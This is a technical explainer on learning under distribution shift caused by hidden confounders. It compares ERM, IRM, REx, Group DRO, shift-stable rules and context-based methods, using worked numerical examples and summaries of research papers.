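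Least squares, the linear form of ERM with squared error, picks the coefficients E[XXᵀ]⁻¹E[XY], where the averages are over environment e. Substituting the equation for Y gives

best coefficients in e = β + E[XXᵀ]⁻¹ΔMγ

Here M is the matrix of second moments of Z in environment e, meaning the averages of its squares and cross-products. If the columns of Θ and Δ all have length one and are perpendicular to one another, the formula simplifies to

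best coefficients in e = β + Δ(M + τ²I)⁻¹Mγ

where I is the identity matrix. The added term is the part of Z's effect that the regression attributes to X. The inputs carry information about Z, so a good predictor uses them as evidence of it, and they are better evidence where Z varies a lot compared with the noise.

Their Proposition 1 follows from this formula. If the second moments of Z differ between two environments, the best coefficients also differ for some γ. They need not differ for every γ, because a change in one component of Z may have no effect if γ gives weight only to another component. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues comment that the best linear model shifts whenever the environment changes, which is slightly more than the proposition proves.

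If V, Z and W are normally distributed and Z averages zero, the true mean of Y given X is linear and has exactly these coefficients. Fitting a more flexible model instead of a straight line would therefore give the same shifting rule.

### One input, with numbers

Take a single input X = Z + W and an outcome Y = X + 2Z + U, so that β = 1 and γ = 2. Let all the variables be normal with mean zero, and let the noise W have variance 1. If Z has variance σ² in some environment, the best slope there is

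1 + 2σ² / (σ² + 1)

In environment C, Z has variance 4 and the best slope is 2.6. In environment D, it has variance 0.25 and the best slope is 1.4. The direct effect of X on Y is 1 in both. A rule with slope b has an excess squared error equal to the variance of X times the squared distance between b and the best slope. The variance of X is 5 in C and 1.25 in D, which gives these results:

| Rule | Slope | Excess loss in C | Excess loss in D |
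|---|---|---|---|
| Best for C | 2.6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Best for D | 1.4 | 7.2 | 0 |
| Least squares on equal amounts of data from both | 2.36 | 0.288 | 1.152 |
| Best compromise slope | 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The pooled slope is closer to 2.6 because inputs far from zero have the most influence on a regression line, and most of those come from C. A flexible model can use a steep slope far from zero, where an example probably came from C, and a gentler one near zero. This reduces the average excess loss from 0.72 to about 0.52, the lowest possible for this mixture under squared error. It can't go lower because most values of X are common enough in both environments to leave an example's source uncertain.

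Suppose now that a developer has labelled data from C but only inputs from D. The standard correction for covariate shift reweights the inputs from C to match those in D, but their outcomes still come from C, where the mean of Y at input x is 2.6x. Any weights that depend only on X therefore give a slope of 2.6, and the excess loss in D stays at 1.8. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues make the same point about their general model. The developer can tell from the inputs that something has changed, since their variance is 1.25 instead of 5, but the correction assumes that the relationship between X and Y is the same.

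### Inputs that the hidden variable does not reach

With several inputs, some combinations of them may be free of Z. Dharmakeerthi and colleagues call the set of such combinations an invariant subspace. They show in Proposition 2 that if the columns of Θ and Δ are perpendicular, as before, the best linear predictor confined to the directions in Θ has the same coefficients in every environment, whatever γ is. Projecting X onto those directions removes the term ΔZ and leaves only V and noise, which have the same distribution everywhere.

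Such directions exist whenever Z affects the inputs along fewer than d directions. The one-input example has none because Z affects its only input, and the ice cream example has none because the weather affects what people wear. These directions are useful only if they help to predict Y. As a possible real case, Dharmakeerthi and colleagues suggest predicting the economic output of European regions from data on rural ones. A measure of urbanisation would shift in urban regions, but a measure of the quality of institutions might not.

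A rule confined to stable directions loses whatever the other inputs could contribute. Proposition 3 states exactly when this is worthwhile for a model trained in one environment and used in another. If the example had a second input that depended on V and noise but not on Z, the stable rule would use only that input and give the original one a coefficient of zero. It would beat ordinary least squares if the original input's best coefficient in the target were closer to zero than to its coefficient in the training environment.

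A model trained in C gives the old input a coefficient of 2.6, while the best coefficient in D is 1.4. Because 1.4 is slightly closer to 2.6 than to zero, dropping the input would increase the model's excess loss in D from 1.8 to 2.45. If the old input had no direct effect on Y (β = 0), its best coefficients would be 1.6 in C and 0.4 in D. Dropping it would then reduce the excess loss in D from 1.8 to 0.2, but for a model trained in D and used in C, it would raise the excess loss from 7.2 to 12.8. Least squares on pooled data from both environments would have an excess loss of at most 1.152 in either, so the rule with stable coefficients, which drops the old input, would have a much larger worst-case excess loss in this case.

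The stability is also limited to the coefficients. When β = 0, the variation in Y that the stable input leaves unexplained includes a contribution from Z, with variance 16 in C and 1 in D. The stable rule predicts the right mean given that input in both environments, but a single estimate of its uncertainty would be wrong in at least one of them. The floor for this input alone is therefore zero under squared error but positive under log loss.

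## Methods that look for one predictor that holds everywhere

ERM minimizes average loss and ignores which environment each example came from. Developers who have environment labels can instead train, for example, a rule that is equally valid in every environment, or one that does as well as possible in its worst environment. The labels are needed only for training, so the trained rule can run in a new environment. These methods can succeed if some feature of the inputs has a stable relation to the outcome, like the inputs that the hidden variable did not affect in the linear model, but a hidden variable may leave no such feature.

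### Three training objectives

Let L(f, e) be the expected loss of rule f in environment e. Worst-group training, usually called group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), chooses the rule with the lowest loss in its worst environment:

minimise over f: the maximum over e of L(f, e)

Risk extrapolation (REx), the method behind the remark that Kirk and Krueger adapted, adds a penalty for unequal losses. In its simpler version, it chooses f to minimise

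sum over e of L(f, e) + λ × variance over e of L(f, e)

With λ = 0 and equal amounts of data from each environment, this is ERM. When λ is large, increasing the loss in an easy environment can lower the objective by bringing the losses closer together.

Krueger and colleagues also describe a version that minimises the largest weighted sum of the losses, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. In the two-town example, nine sevenths of town A's distribution minus two sevenths of town B's is the distribution of a town where it is always sunny. This version therefore protects against more extreme climates than those in the data.

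*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced invariant risk minimisation (IRM). IRM splits a rule into a representation φ, which turns the input into features, and a final predictor w, which turns the features into a prediction. It minimises the total loss on the condition that w is the best possible predictor from φ(X) in each environment separately. For log loss and squared error, this requires the average of Y given φ(X) to be the same in every environment.

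This condition is hard to enforce, because checking one representation means solving a separate optimisation problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, replaces w with a single number that multiplies every prediction, and minimises

sum over e of [L(f, e) + λ × (slope of L(w × f, e) in w, at w = 1)²]

If f is the best rule in an environment, rescaling its predictions can't help, so the slope is zero. But the slope can also be zero when f is wrong in ways that rescaling all its predictions together wouldn't fix.

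### An example with a stable rule

Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate IRM with two inputs, one a cause of Y and the other an effect of it:

X1 = noise with variance σ²

Y = X1 + noise with variance σ²

X2 = Y + noise with variance 1

In the two training environments, σ² is 10 and 20. The best coefficient for predicting Y from X1 alone is 1 in both. With both inputs, the best coefficients are 1/(σ² + 1) for X1 and σ²/(σ² + 1) for X2, so they depend on the environment. ERM puts almost all its weight on X2 because X2 is nearly an exact copy of Y in the training data.

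The table shows the linear rule each method chooses and that rule's squared error. REx and IRM use a very heavy penalty. The last two columns give the errors in new environments. In one, σ² falls to 0.1. In the other, σ² is 10 but the noise in X2 has variance 100.

| Method | Coefficient of X1 | Coefficient of X2 | Loss, σ² = 10 | Loss, σ² = 20 | Loss, σ² = 0.1 | Loss, noisy X2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
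| ERM, equal data | 0.063 | 0.938 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 87.9 |
| Group DRO | 0.048 | 0.952 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 90.7 |
| REx | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| IRM | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 0.1 | 10 |

IRM finds the invariant rule, which uses X1 alone. Its loss is more than ten times that of ERM in both training environments, but stays the same however unreliable X2 becomes. Arjovsky and colleagues allow environments that change X1 and X2 in any way, and the invariant rule is the only one whose worst-case loss over all of them is finite. Someone who expected only mild changes would do better with ERM.

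The IRMv1 penalty works here because the slope for the ERM rule is 0.59 in one environment and −0.59 in the other. Smaller predictions would reduce the error where σ² is 10, and larger ones would reduce it where σ² is 20. ERM doesn't correct for this because it uses only the average, in which the two slopes cancel. However, IRMv1 scores the invariant rule as better than the ERM rule only if the penalty weight λ is above about 41.

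REx chooses the wrong input because Y is noisier in one environment than in the other. The invariant rule therefore has unequal losses, while X2 alone gives a loss of 1 in both. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx performs poorly when the noise in Y varies between environments. Their theorem for linear models assumes that the inputs include all the causes of Y and that the environments change only the inputs. Under these assumptions, a rule has the true causal coefficients if its losses are equal across environments that set each input to three different values.

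*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows more generally when IRM is better than ERM. Under covariate shift, both reach the same rule and need similar amounts of data. IRM has an advantage when some inputs are effects of Y or share a hidden cause with it, as long as other features predict Y in the same way everywhere. ERM then remains biased even with unlimited data, while IRM comes close to the invariant rule. This guarantee covers linear and polynomial models and requires enough environments. It also assumes that the mean and variance of Y given the stable features are the same in every environment. IRM can therefore work despite a hidden confounder, but it fails when a change in the confounder's distribution leaves no feature with a stable relation to Y.

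### The two towns have no stable rule

In the two-town example, the only input is whether a person is wearing shorts, so a representation can either keep that fact or discard it. If it keeps the fact, the correct prediction for people in shorts differs between the towns. If it discards the fact, the correct prediction is the overall share of people who buy ice cream, which is 0.74 in A and 0.18 in B. Neither representation is invariant, so no rule satisfies IRM's condition. Ignoring the inputs would give a stable rule in the example with X1 and X2, because Y averages zero in every environment, but not here, because the weather changes how many people buy ice cream.

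The practical methods still return a rule. With log loss, Group DRO predicts 0.74 for people in shorts and 0.26 for everyone else. REx reaches the same rule if its penalty is very heavy, and so does IRMv1 if it rescales the log odds. In any weather, the chance that a person either wears shorts and buys ice cream or does neither is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

The rule's expected loss is therefore 0.573 in every town. The table compares the rule with two others for the same towns.

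| Rule | Prediction, in shorts | Prediction, not in shorts | Loss in A | Loss in B | Excess loss in A | Excess loss in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM, equal data | 0.713 | 0.236 | 0.595 | 0.547 | 0.090 | 0.106 |
| Group DRO, REx and IRMv1 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.067 | 0.131 |
| Lowest worst-case excess loss | 0.703 | 0.228 | 0.604 | 0.539 | 0.098 | 0.098 |

The shared rule has the same loss in both towns, but it falls further short of the best rule in B, where purchases are easier to predict. The best rule has a loss of 0.442 in B and 0.506 in A. The shared rule is also worse than ERM in B. It passes the IRMv1 test without being invariant. In A, both of its predictions are too low. Moving both further from 50% would improve the prediction for people in shorts and worsen the other, and the two effects cancel exactly. In B, both predictions are too high, and the effects cancel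 again.

ERM would learn the same shared rule if three sevenths of the data came from B. This follows from a general result by Arjovsky and colleagues. Under standard technical conditions, a rule that minimises the worst loss also meets the first-order condition for minimising some weighted average of the losses. At the optimum, no small change can lower the loss in all the environments with the highest loss at once, because that would lower the maximum. Some weighting of those environments must therefore make their loss gradients cancel. With log loss and a flexible model, the rule is what ERM would learn from data pooled with those weights.

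Group DRO therefore chooses different weights from ERM but still returns a compromise between the towns. Arjovsky and colleagues also consider a version that subtracts a baseline from each environment's loss before taking the maximum. If the baseline is the lowest loss possible in that environment, the method returns the last rule in the table. That rule treats the two towns more evenly, but it is also a weighted average and is wrong in both.

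### What IRM needs from the training environments

IRM may not find an invariant rule even when one exists. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses a model with a yes-or-no outcome Y and two kinds of normally distributed features. The stable features have the same relation to Y in every environment, while the means and variances of the environmental features depend on the environment. The input is a mixture from which each feature could in principle be recovered, and each environment has unlimited data.

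If the mixing is linear and there are k environmental features, IRM uses only the stable features when it has more than k training environments, except in degenerate cases. With k or fewer environments, IRM's best solution relies on environmental features if the environmental means are linearly independent.

For example, suppose two environmental features each have variance 1. When Y is "yes", their means are 1 and 0.5 in the first environment, and 0.5 and 1 in the second. When Y is "no", the signs are reversed. Each feature alone relates differently to Y in the two environments, but their sum appears invariant because its mean when Y is "yes" is 1.5 in both. IRM will use the sum because it lowers the loss. In a third environment, where both means are −1 when Y is "yes", the sum favors the wrong label. Adding that environment to the training data would reveal that the sum isn't invariant,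 but with a hundred environmental features, developers might need more than a hundred environments.

If the mixing is nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a rule that almost satisfies IRMv1 but fails elsewhere. The rule uses only the stable features for inputs near those typical of the training environments, and all the features for other inputs. With many environmental features, nearly all the training data are near these typical inputs, so the penalty is tiny. In a new environment whose means are far enough away, nearly all inputs are far from the typical ones, and the rule behaves like ERM. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to Y strongly enough, the rule is wrong more than about 97% of the time. The theorem shows that the IRMv1 objective allows such a solution, but not that training would find it.

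Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments covered the whole range of possible environments, ERM could be expected to do just as well. This is compatible with the remark by Krueger and colleagues that ERM fails even with data from every environment, because the two claims concern different kinds of inputs. In the nonlinear construction, inputs from different environments hardly overlap, so the environment can be identified from the input and ERM can adapt its predictions. ERM cannot do this in Coloured MNIST or the two-town example, where the same inputs occur in every environment.

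Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, identify a failure that adding more environments does not necessarily fix. They simplify Coloured MNIST to two inputs, shape and colour. Shape matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while colour matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In the test environment, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

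With labels of 1 and −1, the invariant rule predicts 0.8 or −0.8 from shape alone. IRMv1 with a very heavy penalty relies on colour even more than ERM does. Its loss in the test environment, measured as half the squared error, is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ERM and 0.18 for the invariant rule. As in the two towns, IRMv1 fails because a rule can pass the rescaling test without being invariant. Adding any number of training environments in which colour matches the label more than 72% of the time would not change the result.

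The full version of IRM avoids this problem but can still select the worse of two invariant rules. Kamath and colleagues give an example with two inputs, each of which supports an invariant rule on its own. The first rule has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the second has a slightly lower loss in all the training environments but a loss of up to 0.50 elsewhere. IRM picks the invariant rule with the lowest training loss, so it selects the second, even though its worst-case loss is higher.

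Whether a pattern that is stable in training stays stable elsewhere depends on how the environments are related. Kamath and colleagues consider environments that vary with a parameter, such as a town's share of sun. If we assume only that the probabilities change continuously with the parameter, even infinitely many training environments may not be enough, because the pattern could change outside the range they cover. If the probabilities are analytic functions of the parameter, their values over any small range determine them everywhere. In that case, with finitely many possible inputs and outcomes, almost any two environments are enough to identify every invariant rule.

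That result assumes exact knowledge of the probabilities. With finite data, the estimates differ slightly from the truth, and exact invariance usually disappears. In one example, after the probabilities were changed by at most 0.005, IRMv1 with an extremely heavy penalty predicted zero for every input. A practical penalty must therefore allow some variation, but Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose its weight.

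### Different shifts need different constraints

Many other methods require the learned features to be statistically independent of the environment, or of an irrelevant attribute such as lighting. The right requirement depends on how that attribute relates to the outcome. Suppose the task is to recognise objects, and photographers choose the lighting to suit the type of object, so the object type Y causes the lighting. Features that identify the object are then correlated with lighting, and a method that requires independence will discard them. The correct requirement in this case is that the features be independent of lighting among objects of the same type.

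If instead a hidden common cause links Y and the lighting, the correct requirement is reversed. The other causes of Y are independent of the lighting overall, but not among examples with the same Y. Once Y is known, the lighting gives information about the hidden cause, and so about which other causes must have been present to produce Y.

In *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022) prove that no single independence requirement is valid for all the kinds of shift they consider, so any algorithm that always imposes the same one will have unequal losses across environments for some dataset. Their method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization, has the developer specify how each attribute is related to Y and uses this to select the independence requirement. On photographs of toys in which lighting depended on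 the type of toy, the correct requirement gave 85.4% accuracy in a new environment, while three incorrect ones gave between 72.7% and 79.7%. The researchers tuned the models on data resembling the test environment, which would not be available if that environment were unknown.

The theorem concerns shifts in irrelevant attributes. Kaur and colleagues assume that the probability of Y given its causal features is the same everywhere, and those features must be recoverable from the input. The two-town example violates this assumption, so knowing the correct causal graph would not give a requirement that makes one rule work in both towns.

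### What stability costs

A stable rule usually gives up information that would be useful in most places. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, give an extreme case in which a model diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray and stylistic features of the image, such as its colouring. Hospital departments have different habits that influence the style, but nobody recorded the department. Under their assumed causal graph, using either input brings in an unstable association, so the only stable rule of the ordinary kind predicts the overall rate of pneumonia for every patient.

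A developer who knows the causal graph can sometimes keep more information by calculating what the relationship would be if the department did not determine the style. But the data don't always allow this calculation. The overall rate of pneumonia is stable only if the process that produces Y does not change, which Subbaswamy and colleagues assume.

For linear models with normally distributed variables, they calculate the squared error of a stable rule. This error is the same in every environment and equals the lowest error possible when the unstable relationships have zero strength. If there is only one unstable relationship and it helps to predict Y, the lowest possible error approaches zero as that relationship becomes stronger, so the gap between it and the stable rule's error grows. The stable rule's error is constant only if the noise in Y is the same in every environment. In Arjovsky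 and colleagues' example, where that noise varied, the invariant rule had a loss of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other.

Whether a stable rule is worth using depends on how large a shift the developer expects. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and colleagues drew the strength of the unstable relationship from a normal distribution centred on its training value. When the standard deviation was below 3.1, a rule that used the unstable relationship had a lower average excess loss than the stable rule. However, its worst error was higher than the stable rule's at every standard deviation they tried.

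They found a similar pattern in hourly bicycle rentals, with the seasons as environments. They trained one model on all four weather measurements and another on humidity and wind speed, the two that appeared stable. In new seasons, the model with all four had a lower average squared error (51 compared with 58), but its error varied three times as widely. The comparison somewhat favoured the stable model, because they chose its inputs using held-out data from all four seasons.

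### Limiting the damage from a hidden confounder

Some methods accept that no invariant rule may exist and try to limit the loss under particular kinds of shift. The one-input linear example shows why the kind of shift matters. There, X = Z + W and Y = X + 2Z + U, so a rule with slope b has the error

Y − bX = (1 − b)W + (3 − b)Z + U

and its expected squared error is

(1 − b)² × Var(W) + (3 − b)² × Var(Z) + Var(U)

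A slope of 1, which is the true effect of X, removes W from the error, so the loss doesn't change if W becomes more variable. A slope of 3 does the same for the hidden confounder Z. No slope removes both, so a developer has to decide which of the two is likely to shift.

Bellot and van der Schaar (2022), in *Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization*, let the training environments determine this. At the best rule for an environment, the gradient of the loss is zero, and IRM requires a rule to satisfy this condition in every environment. With a hidden confounder, the true causal rule doesn't satisfy it. In the example, X is correlated with the error that a slope of 1 leaves, because both contain Z. But the average product of the two is 2 × Var(Z), which is the same in every environment if only W changes. The method of Bellot and van der Schaar therefore requires equal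 gradients instead of zero gradients, by minimising

average loss + λ × variance across environments of the gradient of the loss

In this example, if the environments differ only in W and λ is very large, the method recovers the causal slope of 1. If they differ only in the variance of Z, like environments C and D, it gives a slope of 3. The excess loss is then 0.8 in C and 3.2 in D, compared with 0.8 in both for the compromise slope of 2.2. The slope of 3 does better under a larger shift of the same kind. If the variance of Z rose to 100, the excess loss would be about 0.04 with a slope of 3 and 61 with a slope of 2.2.

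Bellot and van der Schaar prove a bound on the loss in any environment whose distribution is a weighted sum of the training distributions, with weights that sum to one and can be negative down to a set limit. The bound is the average training loss plus two terms that grow as the limit allows more negative weights. The first term measures how much the gradients differ between environments, and training can reduce it. The second measures how much the average of Y² differs between environments, which no choice of rule can change. The guarantee covers shifts in the hidden variable only if those shifts already appear among the training environments.

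*Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified* (Kostin, Gnecco and Yang, 2024) studies how robust a predictor can be when the new environment shifts in a direction absent from the training data. In its linear model, each environment adds its own shift to the inputs. The distribution of the hidden confounder stays the same, and nothing else affects Y directly. P(Y given X) can still change, because a shift in the inputs changes what can be inferred from them about the confounder. The developer must also know an upper limit on the size of the new shifts.

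With several inputs, the training environments reveal the causal coefficients only in the directions in which they shifted the inputs. In other directions, different causal coefficients fit the training data equally well. Kostin and colleagues therefore calculate the worst loss over all the coefficients that fit, assuming an upper limit on their overall size. Shifts in unseen directions add the following to the loss:

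γ × (c + r)²

Here γ is the permitted strength of those shifts, c is the largest possible size of the unknown part of the causal coefficients, and r is the size of the rule's own coefficients in those directions. The sizes add because the unknown coefficients could point the opposite way from the rule's. Setting r to zero still leaves γ × c², so the guaranteed loss grows in proportion to γ, whatever the developer does.

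The best rule ignores the inputs in the unseen directions if γ is above a certain threshold and uses them partially if γ is below it. Kostin and colleagues tested this on gene activity in single cells, where the environments were experiments that switched off different genes. Methods designed for shifts seen in training performed best when the test data contained only such shifts. When the test data included unseen shifts, those methods did worse than ordinary least squares, while the new method's loss stayed relatively stable.

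*Boosted Control Functions* (Gnecco, Peters and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of protection to nonlinear relationships. Their model assumes that a recorded variable, such as the hospital or the geographic location, shifts the average of the inputs, while the hidden influences on X and Y keep the same joint distribution. Developers need this variable only in training. The method builds on control functions, a technique from economics that predicts the inputs from the recorded variable and uses the prediction errors as evidence of the hidden influences. Gnecco and colleagues prove that their rule has the lowest possible worst-case loss under the shifts in the model, even when the data don't determine the true effect of X on Y. If the training data don't cover the inputs that occur later, the developer must assume how the rule extends to them.

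The recorded variable may also affect Y directly, provided that this effect is linear and is determined by the inputs and their hidden influences together. The condition, as Gnecco and colleagues state it, can cover a change in the average of a hidden confounder that is detectable in X. Suppose that Z and W both have variance 1 in the linear example, and only the average of Z differs between environments. The slope of 3 then has the same loss in every environment, however far the average moves. But its excess loss is always 2, because a local rule could use a slope of 2 and the local average of Z.

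## Recovering the hidden variable from context or proxy measurements

The methods so far are designed to find one rule that ignores the hidden variable or is robust to it. The alternative is to infer the hidden variable, or at least its distribution, and adjust the prediction accordingly. The evidence can come from the rest of the input, other people in the same town, or an extra measurement. A reader of Kirk and Krueger's post raised this possibility as an objection to their whole argument.

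### The objection and the reply

In a comment headed *OOD misgeneralisation is unlikely to be a direct x-risk from superintelligence*, a reader argued that the post wrongly assumes that a learning algorithm can't discover unrecorded variables. The reader said a deep neural network could learn that shorts, sunscreen and ice cream go together and infer a common cause, although a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) could not. The reader compared this to Gregor Mendel, who inferred the existence of inherited factors he couldn't observe. The authors replied that a model trained on a fixed dataset could hypothesise such variables, but could never determine which ones, or which of their values, were correct without environment labels or data from interventions. They added that Mendel needed to intervene to make his discovery.

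The objection is right when the input contains enough information about the hidden variable. Suppose each record in the two-town example also says whether the person has sunscreen, sunglasses and a cold drink. Each item is carried by 70% of people in the sun and 10% of people out of it, and is independent of everything else given the weather. For someone in shorts who has all three items, the correct prediction is 0.900 in town A and 0.895 in town B, so the concept shift almost disappears. For someone in shorts who has only one, the correct predictions are 0.84 and 0.31, so the concept shift remains.

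The contrast between neural networks and random forests is mistaken, though, because all sufficiently flexible models approach the same predictions. If X is a single fact about clothes, a deeper network can't get more than that fact out of it.

The reply is too strong as a claim about prediction, because ERM can use sunscreen as evidence without identifying what sunscreen and ice cream have in common, just as it used people's accents earlier. It is more defensible as a claim about causes, since different causal structures can produce the same records of clothes, sunscreen and purchases.

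### A sample from the same environment

Even if one person's record says little about the town, many people's records can say a lot. Suppose the model receives, along with X, a sample S of inputs from other people in the same environment, without their outcomes. Such a sample is called context. If the people in it are independent draws, S adds nothing about Y once the environment is known. The derivation of the floor under log loss then works as before, with X and S together as the input:

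smallest average excess loss = I(Y; E given X, S) = I(Y; E given X) − I(Y; S given X)

We still measure the excess against the best rule for each environment that uses X alone. Context reduces the lowest possible excess by exactly the amount of information it provides about the outcome.

In town A, 68% of people wear shorts, and in town B 26% do. If 14 people out of a sample of 20 are in shorts, this favours A by

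(0.68 / 0.26)¹⁴ × (0.32 / 0.74)⁶ ≈ 4,600 to 1

A model trained by ERM on such samples from both towns will therefore predict 0.853 for the next person in shorts, which is the right answer for A. If only 9 of the 20 are in shorts, the sample is ambiguous and the model predicts 0.65. Averaged over all the samples that could turn up, the floor falls quickly:

| People in the sample | Floor, in nats |
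|---|---|
| 0 | 0.098 |
| 5 | 0.046 |
| 20 | 0.007 |

This assumes that the developer observes each person on a different day. People observed on the same day share the weather, so the developer can infer it from a same-day sample. Seeing 14 out of 20 people in shorts would then favour sun by 4⁸, or about 65,000 to 1, and the model would predict 0.9. That is better than the best rule for the town, which has to average over sunny and cloudy days.

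### Diversity teaches the mapping from context to rule

A model trained only on A and B learns to distinguish those two towns, which helps little in other towns. In a new town that is sunny 30% of the time, 38% of people wear shorts and the correct prediction for them is 0.605. A large sample from this town looks more like B than A, so the model predicts 0.346. Without context it would have predicted 0.713, which is closer. A larger sample only raises the probability the model assigns to being in B.

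Training on many climates fixes this. A town that is sunny a share p of the time has a shorts rate of r = 0.2 + 0.6p, so the shorts rate reveals p, and p determines the rule. Substituting p = (r − 0.2)/0.6 into the formula for people in shorts gives

correct prediction = 1.167 − 0.213/r

At r = 0.38 this is 0.605, as expected. Each training town supplies a point on this curve, and a flexible model trained on enough towns can apply the curve to a new one. The extra towns make this method work, whereas without context a hundred towns were no better than two.

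The samples need to be larger than the 20 people who were enough to separate A from B. Near r = 0.38, a prediction read off the curve has a typical error of about 0.16 with a sample of 20 people and about 0.02 with 1,000.

*Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017) develops the general version of this idea for problems such as sorting blood cells. A machine measures thousands of cells from each patient, and an expert separates the relevant type from the rest by drawing boundaries on scatter plots. The boundaries differ between patients, but the expert places them by looking only at how that patient's cells are distributed. Marginal transfer learning imitates this by learning a function of two arguments, an input x and the distribution P(X) it came from, which is represented by a sample. Training is ordinary ERM on these extended inputs.

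Blanchard and colleagues assume that the training and test environments are drawn at random from the same collection of possible environments. They prove that their method approaches the lowest possible average loss as the number of environments and the number of samples from each grow. They also show that the function that achieves this loss is optimal in almost every environment, not just on average, provided that P(Y given X) is a function of P(X). Towns that differ only in climate satisfy this condition. The method did better than pooling on one synthetic and three real datasets.

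### What unlabelled inputs cannot reveal

Context does not help if the hidden variable affects only Y, because the inputs then contain no information about it. In the version of the two-towns example where people choose shorts by tossing a coin, the floor is 0.168 nats however many people the sample contains. Telling the towns apart would require outcomes or some other measurement.

Context can also mislead when the inputs do vary between towns. Suppose that in town C it is sunny 10% of the time, but shorts are in fashion, and people wear them 90% of the time when it is sunny and about 66% of the time when it isn't. The shorts rate is 68%, the same as in A. A model trained on towns with ordinary habits will predict 0.853 for people in shorts, while the correct prediction is 0.21. Adding towns like C to the training data would make the model less confident, but it still couldn't give the right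 answer for both A and C, because the two towns have the same P(X) but different rules.

A third problem arises when the hidden variable never varied in training. If every training town is sunny 80% of the time, the shorts rate differs between samples only by chance and doesn't help predict purchases. A model trained with ERM therefore won't learn to use it, and will still predict 0.853 in a town where hardly anyone wears shorts.

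*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues, 2023) gives developers a test to run before relying on context. For context to help, the sample S must add information about the environment E beyond what the single input X provides, or I(E; S given X) > 0, and the environment must add information about the outcome Y beyond what X provides, or I(Y; E given X) > 0. If the sample identifies the environment completely, the second condition is also sufficient. Developers can estimate both quantities by training models with and without the sample and the environment label and comparing their losses.

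In tests on two standard image benchmarks, context didn't help. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and the style is almost always clear from a single picture, so context adds little. On OfficeHome, a sample of pictures helps identify their source, but even the true source label didn't improve object recognition. Neither result is evidence against using context where concept shift does occur.

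Their results on hourly bicycle rentals are more worrying. When they trained models on three seasons and tested them on winter, the mean squared error rose from 2.09 to 5.7 with context and from 2.21 to 6.08 without it. Context barely helped in a season unlike those in training, but it did make the problem easy to detect. A score based on the whole sample separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, while a score based on single inputs was only slightly better than chance.

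Detecting that a sample is unfamiliar can be enough if a safer rule is available. On a version of Coloured MNIST, Müller and colleagues used an ordinary model when the sample looked familiar and a rule based on shape alone when it did not. This combination was 84.1% accurate in the training environments and 73.1% accurate in the environment where colour is misleading. The ordinary model alone was 84.6% and 10.2% accurate, respectively. However, they assumed the shape rule was already known, and no such rule exists in the two towns.

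### Experiments with context

Handwriting is a good test because the same mark can mean different things when different people write it. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund et al., 2020) shows a mark that could be a "2" or an "a". The paper's model classifies it as "2" when given two unlabelled characters from the same writer, but correctly classifies it as "a" when given 50.

The method trains a model to adapt well. Each training step takes a batch of examples from one environment, adjusts the model using only the inputs, and then measures the adjusted model's loss on the outcomes. The gradient of that loss is used to update the model and any parameters of the adjustment procedure. In one version, a second network turns each input in the batch into a list of numbers, and the prediction network receives the average of these lists. Another version recalculates the averages and variances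 that the network uses to rescale its internal signals.

In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) instead feed the earlier inputs one by one to a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. A transformer can look up the single example that matters, which averaging could obscure. They prove that without context their method learns the pooled predictor. With a long enough context from a training environment, its loss approaches that of the best rule for that environment, provided the context reveals the features of the environment that matter for the prediction.

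The guarantee for new environments covers a model with two labels, where the inputs for each label follow a normal distribution. An unlabelled sample then forms two clusters, but it doesn't reveal which label each cluster has. A context-based algorithm can assign the labels by comparing the new environment with the training environments, and it predicts optimally if the new environment is closer to some training environment than to any training environment with its labels swapped.

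Both groups tested their methods on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters sorted by writer. The test writers were absent from training. The "mixed" rows give results for training batches or contexts that combined several writers.

| Experiment | Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | ERM | 80.1% | 62.9% |
| | Averaged context, mixed | 81.5% | 64.4% |
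| | Averaged context | 85.7% | 67.8% |
| | Recalculated rescaling | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Gupta and colleagues | ERM | 79.3% | 59.0% |
| | Transformer, no context at test time | 78.7% | 59.8% |
| | Transformer, 25 characters | 87.2% | 69.3% |
| | Transformer, 100 characters | 87.8% | 70.6% |
| | Transformer, 100 characters, mixed | 80.9% | 62.9% |

In the mixed rows, the network and the data were the same, but most of the gain disappeared, so it came from seeing characters that belong together. The first 25 characters provided most of the gain.

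Other results need more caution. On Camelyon17, which contains images of tissue from several hospitals, Gupta and colleagues' transformer scored 90.8% with 100 context images, while ERM scored 68.6%. But the transformer scored 92.0% with no context at all, and training on contexts that mixed the hospitals made almost no difference, so the improvement over ERM did not come from information about the current hospital. On images with artificial corruptions such as blur, Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy from 69.8% to 80.9%, but recalculating the rescaling at test time, with no special training, gave 79.4%. These corruptions don't change an image's correct label, so the shift is mostly covariate shift.

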